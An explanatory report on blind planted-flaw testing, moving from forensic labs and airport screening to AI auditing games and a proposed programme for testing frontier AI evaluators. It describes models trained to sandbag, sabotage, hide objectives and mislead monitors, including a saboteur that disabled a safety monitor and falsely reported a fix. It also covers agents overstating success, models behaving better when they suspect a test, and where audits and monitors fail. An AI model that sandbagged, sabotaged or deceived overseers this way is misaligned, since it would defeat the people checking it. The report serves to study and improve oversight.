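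One solution is to plant faults as rarely as they occur naturally, but this is very slow. Measuring a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 planted faults. An examiner would need 6,000 cases at one planted fault per 100 cases, or 1,200 at Houston's rate of one in 20.

Airports plant faults all the time, so screeners are tested under their normal working conditions. X-ray machines use software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns within moments whether they caught it. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners never see one, but they regularly see fake ones, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

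Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) found that these results can be used to judge individual screeners, but only with a large and varied collection of images and enough results for each person. Otherwise a screener who got easy images would look better than a colleague who got hard ones. The software also tests only one part of the job, so a screener could catch every fake bomb on the screen while undercover agents got through the checkpoint because of a failure elsewhere.

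### What followed a failure

The Energy Star test led to quick changes because it exposed a simple problem. Waters (2010) writes in *Energy Star program is under fire* that in early April 2010, less than two weeks after the GAO released its report, Senator Susan Collins was preparing to propose a reform and the agencies had announced steps of their own. From 2011, manufacturers needed an approved laboratory to test their products and an independent body to certify them.

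The airport tests had a more dramatic consequence, but their benefit is less obvious. The TSA's acting head lost the job after the results leaked, according to The Washington Times (2015). Earlier tests had also gone poorly, and *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) counted eight rounds of covert tests since 2004. After another round in 2017, the inspector general made eight recommendations, and a member of Congress called the secret briefing on the results "disturbing", as International Airport Review reports. The acting head may have deserved to be replaced, but a checkpoint depends on machines, procedures and thousands of staff, all of which had failed.

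When researchers planted errors in scientific manuscripts, reviewers missed most of them, but journals changed almost nothing. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers, and journals had no good replacements for them. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that journals could use test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers find problems, as the *British Medical Journal*'s researchers had already done. Researchers learned a lot about reviewers in general from these tests, but journals did not go on to use them to choose better reviewers.

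Planting flaws can also have consequences for the examiner. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly sent flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, to see whether they would notice. The maintainers hadn't agreed to the test, and when they found out in 2021, they banned the whole university from contributing and spent weeks checking its earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Houston's analysts don't know which cases are fake either, but their managers and the police agreed to the programme in advance, and somebody always knows where the fake evidence is.

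Houston's programme has lasted longer than most. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) records that the quality staff submitted 350 blind cases in 2024, and that officials from Colorado's state investigation bureau came to study the programme after allegations of data manipulation in Colorado. Analysts have good reasons to cooperate, because they can cite their results in court and the laboratory has responded to problems by changing its procedures rather than punishing anyone. They might be less willing to help improve the fake cases if they could lose their jobs for failing one. But the laboratory has not reported any analyst failing in the results published so far, so we don't know how it would treat one who did.

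## How well do AI auditors find flaws planted in models?

AI researchers have also run planted-flaw tests, which they call auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team has to find out what it is. The auditors may be people or AI agents, and both have had very mixed results.

### The first human teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They invented dozens of odd behaviors that reward models supposedly scored highly, and the model learned to produce them and conceal why. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, auditors had to find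 the single motive behind these behaviors.

Four teams each had up to three days to find the model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model as it runs. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

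This suggests that access matters a lot, and an outside evaluator who only has a model's public interface is in much the same position as the fourth team. But one team's loss is weak evidence, because that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Marks and colleagues couldn't rerun the game with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, solved this problem by using AI agents, which can replay the same game from scratch any number of times. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on their first idea, so the researchers also ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning, which supports the idea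 that the fourth human team lost because it lacked access. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so its success rate may be too high.

A different agent did much better at an easier job. Researchers told it which behaviour to look for, and in 88% of runs it wrote a test that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. The two jobs are too different to compare directly, but discovering an unknown flaw is clearly much harder than confirming a suspected one. Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but with such a small sample, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A person also had to read through many suspicious transcripts to pick out the real problems.

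Training data seems to have been especially useful. Anthropic says interpretability tools helped auditors win the game by letting them trace the model's odd behaviour back to the data. In 2026 Anthropic tried the game with a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The technology site Noqta reports that agents with this tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without it. An evaluator who used the tool once would therefore still usually miss the motive.

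### Games that include sound models

Marks and colleagues gave their teams no sound models, so their game couldn't measure the false alarm rate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included some in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could let a model hide a dangerous ability from an evaluator. The researchers came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

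One team prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones. Each sandbagger scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password, which proved it was hiding an ability. To make the auditors' job harder, the team also gave some of the models, both sound and flawed, harmless oddities such as using too many double negatives.

The auditors were a team of three or four people with 160 working hours between them. At this stage they could study the models but not retrain them. They relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three sound models of sandbagging. They reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the sandbagger they had missed.

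One of the sound models, Yew, was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors had the original for comparison and knew that the original was sound, but the rules didn't let them investigate which model Yew came from. They expected Yew to be more capable than the small model, became suspicious when it wasn't, and ended up 95% sure that it was sandbagging.

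The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought back much of its hidden ability, so they caught it. They also cleared one of the sound models. But they had no time to retrain Oak, the sandbagger they had already caught, on the hacking test where it underperformed. Their confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%, which counted as a miss. They judged two of the five models correctly in the end. Later analysis showed that the same training would probably have exposed Oak too. But the training also improved some sound models, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

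Before this, the auditors had played a practice game with simpler models. The table compares all three results with a more successful test at Anthropic, in which the planted flaw was sabotage.

| Test | Flawed models caught | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| The main game, without retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| The main game, with retraining | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
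| Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers in each of the three rounds, but their warnings were useful in the practice game and misleading in the main one. Without retraining, they flagged half of the flawed models and all of the sound ones, so a warning halved the odds that a model was flawed (0.5 ÷ 1). A government that trusted the auditors would have held back all three sound models and released Cedar, the sandbagger they missed. If Taylor and colleagues had left out the sound models, the auditors would have seemed to do equally well in all three rounds.

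These samples are tiny, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't be used to estimate detection rates. The auditors also probably overstated their confidence, because they could win only if they were at least 90% sure that a model was sandbagging. Still, the result is a serious warning about black-box testing, because the auditors worked hard and ended up confident in the wrong answers.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

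Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. They trained three saboteurs, which did things like delete data or give unhelpful answers when working on Anthropic's own projects. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them switched off the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed. For comparison, the researchers also included two models that weren't saboteurs.

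An AI agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. Then Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

The test was easier than the sandbagging game because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, and that is closer to what Taylor's auditors faced. With only three saboteurs in the test, the true detection rate could be as low as 29%, even for sabotage this obvious. Still, this is one of the most useful tests so far, because it applied a lighter version of a real audit, with the usual tools and human auditor, to models whose true state was known.

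The human, Bowman, was essential because the AI agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and it nearly always flagged them in its summaries of individual conversations. But the sound models also misbehaved in minor ways, and the evidence of sabotage was hard to see once the agent had combined thousands of conversations into one report. Bowman found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

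### AuditBench

These games used only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third writes programs that pass a set of tests without solving the problem, then presents them as complete solutions.

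The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations in which an AI showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI that had it. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two methods of discouraging confession.

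The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used text completion, in which a model continues raw text instead of replying to a user. A second AI model wrote a variety of texts for it to continue. The table shows some of the other results.

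| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating what a user might say next, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, a program that tests models automatically | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

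Some behaviours were far easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts across all four versions of the model, but found the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With Petri's results, it found the concern for animals in 37 attempts and the habit of agreeing in 41. An evaluator with a good average could therefore miss one kind of flaw almost every time. The 896 attempts give a fairly precise success rate for this benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence about flaws in general because they cover just 14 kinds.

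### How the flaw was planted

The agent's success depended heavily on how researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools and the same 14 behaviours, its average success rate was 51.3% when researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. The rate was 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger training.

The best tool's lead came almost entirely from the models trained on documents. It succeeded with 86.6% of those given the weaker training against confession and 82.6% of those given the stronger, or about 85% on average. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded with about 31% of the models trained on conversations. The difference makes sense because a model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when given raw text to continue.

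The 58% therefore depends partly on how many models of each kind the researchers included. The same tool would have scored about 85% on a benchmark of only document-trained models and about 31% on one of only conversation-trained models. On the hardest quarter of the models, none of the tools raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

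Two evaluators' detection rates are comparable only if both examined the same models, or models whose flaws were planted in the same way. If METR found 50% of the flaws in one set of models and Apollo found 25% in another, METR could still be the worse evaluator, because the flaws in its set may have been planted in a way that made them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them best resembles a future frontier model.

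Planting a flaw doesn't always work. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, and only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to use. The main results come from larger models, all of which showed their behaviour more than the original model did. But an examiner should always check that a planted flaw is there, because otherwise an auditor who rightly finds nothing will appear to have missed something.

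### When good evidence doesn't help

AuditBench's other main lesson is that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check made little difference to the agent's investigations, or even harmed them. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

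In two thirds of the attempts in which the agent could have used simple text completion, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. The versions in which a second AI model wrote the inputs did better mainly because the agent didn't have to come up with them itself.

Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them. Half of these investigations followed up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the agent rarely raised on its own. The tool meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these confessions.

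Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, one interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for faked solutions. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

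The same thing happened in the smaller games. Taylor's auditors had a detector that correctly and consistently signalled deception in Cedar, but they didn't trust it enough to act on it. They had some reason for this, because the detector also reacted to the harmless double negatives in other models. At Anthropic, the AI agent recorded the sabotage and then left it out of its overall report. We can therefore split DeAngelo's probability of discovering a flaw into two steps:

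P(discover) = P(evidence appears) × P(auditor recognises it, given that it appears)

If a tool brings out evidence of 90% of flaws and the auditor recognises that evidence 40% of the time, the auditor finds 36% of the flaws. A better tool could add at most four percentage points, whereas better judgement could more than double the total. An evaluator's list of tools, or the access a company gives it, is therefore poor evidence of how much it will find. Measuring that requires testing the whole team with its usual tools and checking whether it reaches the right conclusion.

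It remains doubtful whether interpretability tools help AI auditors. In AuditBench, they helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at auditing models with the stronger training against confession. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that current interpretability tools give AI investigators no clear gains. These findings don't necessarily contradict the results of the first auditing game, because auditors there could combine interpretability tools with a search of the training data.

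### Newer tools and stronger investigators

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it on about 600 models they had built with known behaviours. With the add-on, AuditBench's agent found the planted behaviour 59% of the time. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the add-on's lead may be only about one point.

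The add-on also raises a lot of false alarms. It tends to describe behaviours from its own training that the audited model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues tried it on Taylor's two sandbaggers, 33% of the answers mentioned sandbagging, compared with about 16% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. That difference is a useful clue but far from proof, though black-box methods had done no better. On a copy of the model from the first auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 planted quirks but never the motive behind them.

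Kane and colleagues instead briefly train a small part of a model on examples of a bad behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour usually picks it up faster than one that doesn't. This method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on. It also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted, the tendency of one of Alibaba's Qwen models to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. But the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to collect examples of it, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

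AuditBench's agent ran on a small model that is now more than a year old, and a stronger one would probably score higher. *How good are slop vestigators*, published in September 2026, gives some idea of what newer models can do, although it uses a real incident rather than a planted flaw. Human investigators had found that OpenAI agents were using an obscure German wiki as a message board. The researchers gave twelve AI models the wiki's records and compared their reports with 38 findings from the human report.

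The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 51.5%. Scores depended mostly on how many of the findings in the human report a model also reported, and partly on how well it summarised the story. More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. So even strong models working alone missed a lot of what people found. They may also have noticed things that people missed, but they got no credit for those because they were scored against the human report.

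The experiment also revealed two problems with using AI models as investigators. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to do the task. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from inside an AI company, even when the researchers altered the records to point to Anthropic. The researchers found no significant sign that the models were protecting OpenAI in particular. But an evaluator that relies on one company's models could miss whatever those models miss, and should at least check important conclusions with a model from another company.

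### What these scores leave out

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Its scoring is also lenient, since an attempt can succeed despite nine wrong guesses. The list of 14 behaviours is public, so an agent that had memorised it could name the same ten every time, without examining any models, and succeed on 40 of the 56. That score of 71% would beat the best tool's. Sheshadri's agent wasn't given the list, so this doesn't explain its results. But a test for evaluators would have to keep the planted flaws secret and count wrong accusations.

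The auditors also knew that they were looking for a planted flaw. AuditBench's agent had instructions to find one in every model, and in the games that included sound models, 40% to 60% of the models were flawed. In ordinary work, where flawed models are presumably much rarer, the prevalence effect may make an evaluator miss more flaws. But AuditBench's agent had far less time than an evaluator who spends weeks on one model, which would make its score too low.

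Most of the planted behaviours were much milder than the dangers that evaluators exist to catch. AuditBench's 14 behaviours include flattery, exaggerated cheerfulness and defending the dignity of inanimate objects, though a few are more serious, such as putting hidden messages into data meant for training other models. We can't assume that an auditor who finds 58% of such behaviours would find 58% of plans to sabotage a laboratory. The only results here for serious sabotage come from three models that made no effort to hide it. We also don't know how closely planted behaviours resemble those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones.

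All the games tested how well auditors examine a model, but much of an evaluator's work is examining the company, including whether its monitoring works and whether staff respond to alerts. The auditors also had no commercial reason to keep quiet about what they found, so the games measured only the first of DeAngelo's two factors, the chance of finding a problem.

None of these studies scores METR, Apollo or any other named outside evaluator. The closest is Anthropic's test of its own audit. Anthropic staff designed the test, took it and graded it. An outside examiner could run the same kind of test on an evaluator. Preparing the models was far more work for Anthropic than the audit, which took one researcher two hours.

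## How should a blind planted-flaw programme for frontier evaluators be built?

AI companies already plant flaws to test their own defences. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models, called monitors, to read records of what their AI agents have done and flag anything suspicious. To test a monitor, the companies invent records in which an agent does something harmful and count how many the monitor flags, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

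In a good programme, an examiner would use planted flaws to test outside evaluators in two ways. In a declared test, evaluators know that the examiner has prepared the models, but not which ones are flawed. In red-team seeding, they know only that some of their ordinary work that year will contain planted flaws.

| Step | Declared test | Red-team seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The examiner prepares one set of flawed and sound models for all evaluators | The examiner adds a few flaws to an assessment that was going ahead anyway |
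| Secrecy | Only the location of the flaws is secret | The existence of the test is secret too |
| Revealing the answers | After every evaluator has submitted its conclusions | As soon as the evaluator submits its conclusions or raises an urgent alarm |
| Number of flaws | Dozens in one round | A few models a year, or more if the flaws are in logs or documents |
| What the score describes | How evaluators compare when they know it's a test | How much an evaluator finds in ordinary work |

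### Who plants the flaws and who holds the key

The examiner should be independent of both the evaluator and the AI company. The company still has to help with red-team seeding, because outsiders can't normally train its models or add records to its logs. But the examiner should choose the flaws and the timing. Otherwise the company could give easy flaws to an evaluator it likes and retaliate against one that has criticised it by setting very hard ones, while appearing to care about quality. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings.

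Britain's AI Security Institute has the skills to be the examiner, since its staff helped build the sandbagging models for the auditing game. It is also an evaluator, so someone else would have to test it.

Before each test, the examiner writes a key that lists each flaw, where it is, and what an evaluator must report to get credit for finding it. A second team, given the key, should confirm that each flaw is present and that someone with the evaluator's access could detect it. The examiner then deposits a locked copy of the key with a third party, so that nobody can change the definition of success afterwards.

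In red-team seeding, one or two senior people at the company also need the key so they can make sure nobody releases the flawed model or uses it for real work. A declared test can avoid this by using models with public weights, which requires no help from any company.

### What to plant

The examiner could plant a behaviour in a model, a false claim in a risk report or an incident in a set of logs. Each would test a different part of the evaluator's work.

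A programme can plant a behaviour by training an existing model, without building a new frontier model. Treutlein and colleagues told an existing Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded its answers. They then removed the instruction and the model's planning from the records, and trained a copy of the model on what remained. The copy learned to sabotage without being told to.

Planting a false claim tests whether an evaluator checks what the company tells it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Suppose a company's draft risk report correctly states that staff took up to a week to review some alerts. The examiner could change this to "within a day" and leave the logs unchanged. An evaluator would find the error by comparing the report with the logs,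 but not by reading the report alone. The false claim should appear only in the private draft given to the evaluator, and the company must correct it before using or publishing the report.

To test whether an evaluator can find an incident in logs, the examiner might write a record of an agent switching off a monitor and put it among thousands of genuine records. This is cheap and creates no dangerous model. It can also show where the evaluator's process fails. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a human reviewer, which may be fewer because later filters can discard some. It wants companies to report both the share that reaches reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. The same two figures would be useful for an evaluator. If its software passes 70% of planted incidents to a person,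 and that person recognises 80% of them as serious, the evaluator finds 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. It should then work on the software first, because the software misses 30% of the planted incidents and the person misses 14%.

### Hiding a flaw in ordinary work

A flawed model is easiest to hide when an evaluator already receives several versions of a model. In its July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research compared the model with pre-release checkpoints, which are copies saved during development. An examiner could have added a flawed checkpoint to that group.

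Planted flaws become harder to disguise as evaluators get better access. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including the training data, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. An evaluator with that access would notice a checkpoint with no history. The examiner could give the checkpoint a real history by training the flaw into a side branch of the run, but this takes more work and more people would have to know. The evaluator might also ask an engineer about the strange checkpoint. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with staff, and a programme that required staff to lie would ruin those conversations.

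Giving evaluators more access makes it easier to plant false claims in documents and false incidents in logs, because evaluators see more of both. The planted records have to agree with the company's other systems, though. If a record shows an agent deleting a file that still exists, a careful evaluator may conclude that the record is false. The examiner should count that as finding the flaw.

### Revealing the answers and publishing scores

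The evaluator should submit its written conclusions before the examiner opens the key. The examiner should reveal the planted flaws the same day, so that they don't affect a decision about releasing the real model or end up in a public report. If the evaluator raises an urgent alarm during the assessment, somebody with the key must be available to say whether the flaw is planted. Otherwise, a planted incident could lead a company's board to stop a product launch.

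The evaluator should also name any flaws it thinks the examiner planted, as Houston's forensic analysts do. This would show how well the examiner disguises them. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, including a bonus for each flaw found. This rule is sensible because such a bonus would encourage false accusations.

Each published score should give the number of flaws planted and found, the number of sound cases and false alarms, and the cases in which the evaluator said it couldn't tell. It should also state what access and how much time the evaluator had. For a declared test, the examiner can publish scores once the round ends. Scores from red-team seeding should cover a year or more, because a single covert test's result is mostly chance and would attract far too much attention.

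### How many flaws are enough?

Ten planted flaws are too few, because finding eight of them is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives the number of planted flaws an evaluator must find without a miss to show a given detection rate. For a rate of at least 90%, the number is 29, because 0.9^n first falls below 5% at n = 29. The table gives this and other targets. Its comparisons between two evaluators assume that the examiner wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

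| What the examiner wants to show | Planted flaws needed |
|---|---|
| The detection rate is at least 90% | 29 with no misses, 46 with one, or 61 with two |
| The detection rate is at least 95% | 59 with no misses |
| One evaluator finds 90% and another 50% | About 20 each |
| One finds 90% and another 70% | About 62 each |
| One finds 90% and another 80% | About 200 each |

The smallest tests are very hard to pass. An evaluator that finds 95% of flaws on average has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so an examiner who used the 29-flaw test to approve evaluators would reject most of the very good ones. With 61 flaws and two misses allowed, the same evaluator's chance of passing rises to 41%.

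Declared tests make comparisons easier because every evaluator can examine the same models. If the better evaluator finds everything the weaker one finds, about 40 shared flaws are enough to tell a 90% detection rate from a 70% one. If they find different flaws, sharing the models doesn't reduce the number of flaws needed.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. An evaluator has to clear 29 sound models in a row to show that its false alarm rate is below 10%. The sound models should also have had similar training to the flawed ones, or the evaluator could spot the flawed models merely by detecting that they had been altered. Kane and colleagues paired each of five flawed models with a control trained on the same questions but with only well-behaved answers.

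Even a control can have unplanted flaws. One of Treutlein's controls gave a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. A referee should therefore check whether each accusation against a control is true before counting it as a false alarm.

These numbers are large compared with how many evaluations evaluators run. A job advertisement, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, mentions evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks", or about 26 a year. If one campaign in 20 included a flawed model, roughly the rate of fake cases in Houston, Apollo would need about 22 years to encounter 29 of them. At one in five, it would need between five and six years, and its staff and methods would have changed by then. Embedded evaluators may produce even fewer reports, since GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least quarterly, which could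 mean as few as four a year from each company.

Planting incidents in logs is the obvious way to get a bigger sample, but the examiner should spread them across several assessments. An evaluator whose search method fails on one set of logs will probably miss many of the incidents there. If the correlation between incidents in the same assessment is 0.1, the correction used earlier for related test prompts implies that 30 incidents in one assessment count as about 8 independent ones. Five incidents in each of six assessments count as about 21.

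A declared round could test 30 flawed and 30 sound models at once. The time this takes depends on how deeply evaluators investigate. Anthropic's auditor took up to two hours to judge five models from automated test results, while the team in the sandbagging game spent 240 working hours on five. At these rates, 60 models would take up to 24 hours with the first approach and 2,880 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time, with the second. Most declared tests will have to be closer to the first approach, so they won't show what an evaluator can find in a long investigation.

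### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Flaws planted for AI tests, like planted software bugs, can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The clearest evidence comes from *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), by a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. The team generated successful attacks in different ways and tested one monitor against them. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the attacks, depending on the method. A company that had tried only the most favourable method could truthfully have reported that its monitor missed 1 attack in 500. The institute calls it an unsolved problem to show that invented attacks represent what agents would do in real use.

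Planted flaws can be too easy to find because the training that creates them leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes, for example on false facts about baking. The training changed the models' internal activity even when they processed unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these changes was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. A flaw that developed during broad training might leave no such trace. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although some models then learned the planted behaviour less well.

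Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers behind the sandbagging game, explain in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that their models underperformed automatically when a password was missing, so the models didn't have to think about when to hide an ability. A natural sandbagger would probably have to work out when to underperform, and an evaluator might see this in its reasoning. But a natural sandbagger might also resist attempts to bring out its abilities, which these models did not. Taylor and Bloom can't tell whether these differences made the sandbagging easier or harder to detect overall.

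The examiner can reduce this problem in several ways but can't eliminate it. One way is to plant the same flaw at different levels of difficulty. For example, three copies of a model could sabotage 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations. If an evaluator runs 2,100 conversations, about the number in Anthropic's test, the chance that the sabotage appears at least once is nearly 100% for the first copy, 88% for the second and 19% for the third. An evaluator that caught the first copy and missed the second probably failed to recognise evidence it had. Missing the third would usually mean only that the behaviour never appeared. A good evaluator could raise these chances by choosing conversations likely to provoke sabotage, and the test would reveal that skill too.

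The programme could also use models with natural flaws that companies have kept. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the version that Anthropic released. When Apollo gave the models no particular goal, the released version schemed half as often as the early one. Apollo had advised against deploying the early version, but later wasn't sure whether that advice had been overcautious. Evaluators now know about that model, so it would make a poor secret test, but companies could keep other flawed checkpoints without announcing them.

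Real logs contain natural flaws as well. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports on 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously overstated its success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170 sessions, and evaded monitoring in about the same number. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't get to work. An examiner could mix sessions like these into an evaluator's logs without having to invent flaws.

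Scores on natural flaws will also tend to be too high, because a collection can include only flaws that somebody has already found. The ground truth about natural misbehaviour is often unknown, which is why *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used planted flaws in its experiments.

Natural flaws are most useful for checking the planted ones. If an evaluator finds 80% of planted log incidents and 75% of natural ones of the same kind, the planted incidents are probably a fair test. If it finds only 30% of the natural ones, the examiner needs to create better planted incidents.

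Finally, the examiner should report results separately for each kind of flaw, as in this invented example.

| Kind of flaw | Found | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident in logs | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| False claim in a risk report | 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| Hidden behaviour in a model | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |

The evaluator found 38 of 60 flaws, or 63%. If the examiner had planted 40 log incidents and 10 of each other kind, its expected score would have been 77%. The overall score, like AuditBench's, depends on the mix of flaws the examiner chose, and it hides this evaluator's weakness at examining models.

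### Evaluators who train for the test

Once scores affect contracts, evaluators will prepare for the test. This is partly good, because an evaluator that gets better at finding planted agents that switch off monitors will also find more real ones. But it would be bad if the evaluator learned to recognise the examiner's habits, such as the writing style of its invented logs or the traces of a particular training method.

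AI developers have the same incentive when they know which tests will decide how their models rank. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes choosing tests at random and keeping them private. The examiner should do the same, and should change its planting methods as well as the flaws. Controls with similar training are probably the best protection, because an evaluator that flags every altered model will then raise many false alarms. The examiner can publish flaws from past tests for researchers to study, but shouldn't reuse them.

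Outsiders can't check whether the planted flaws are fair if the flaws are kept secret. A small group of specialists who don't work for any evaluator could review them in private.

### Models that notice a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved better when it suspected a test. When researchers removed o3's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such reasoning in other cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test could therefore have detected only about half the misbehaviour that would have occurred if o3 hadn't been suspicious.

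Models' suspicion is also getting harder to see. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed they had recognised who they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity 6.5% of the time, but mentions of it by the model only 0.8% of the time.

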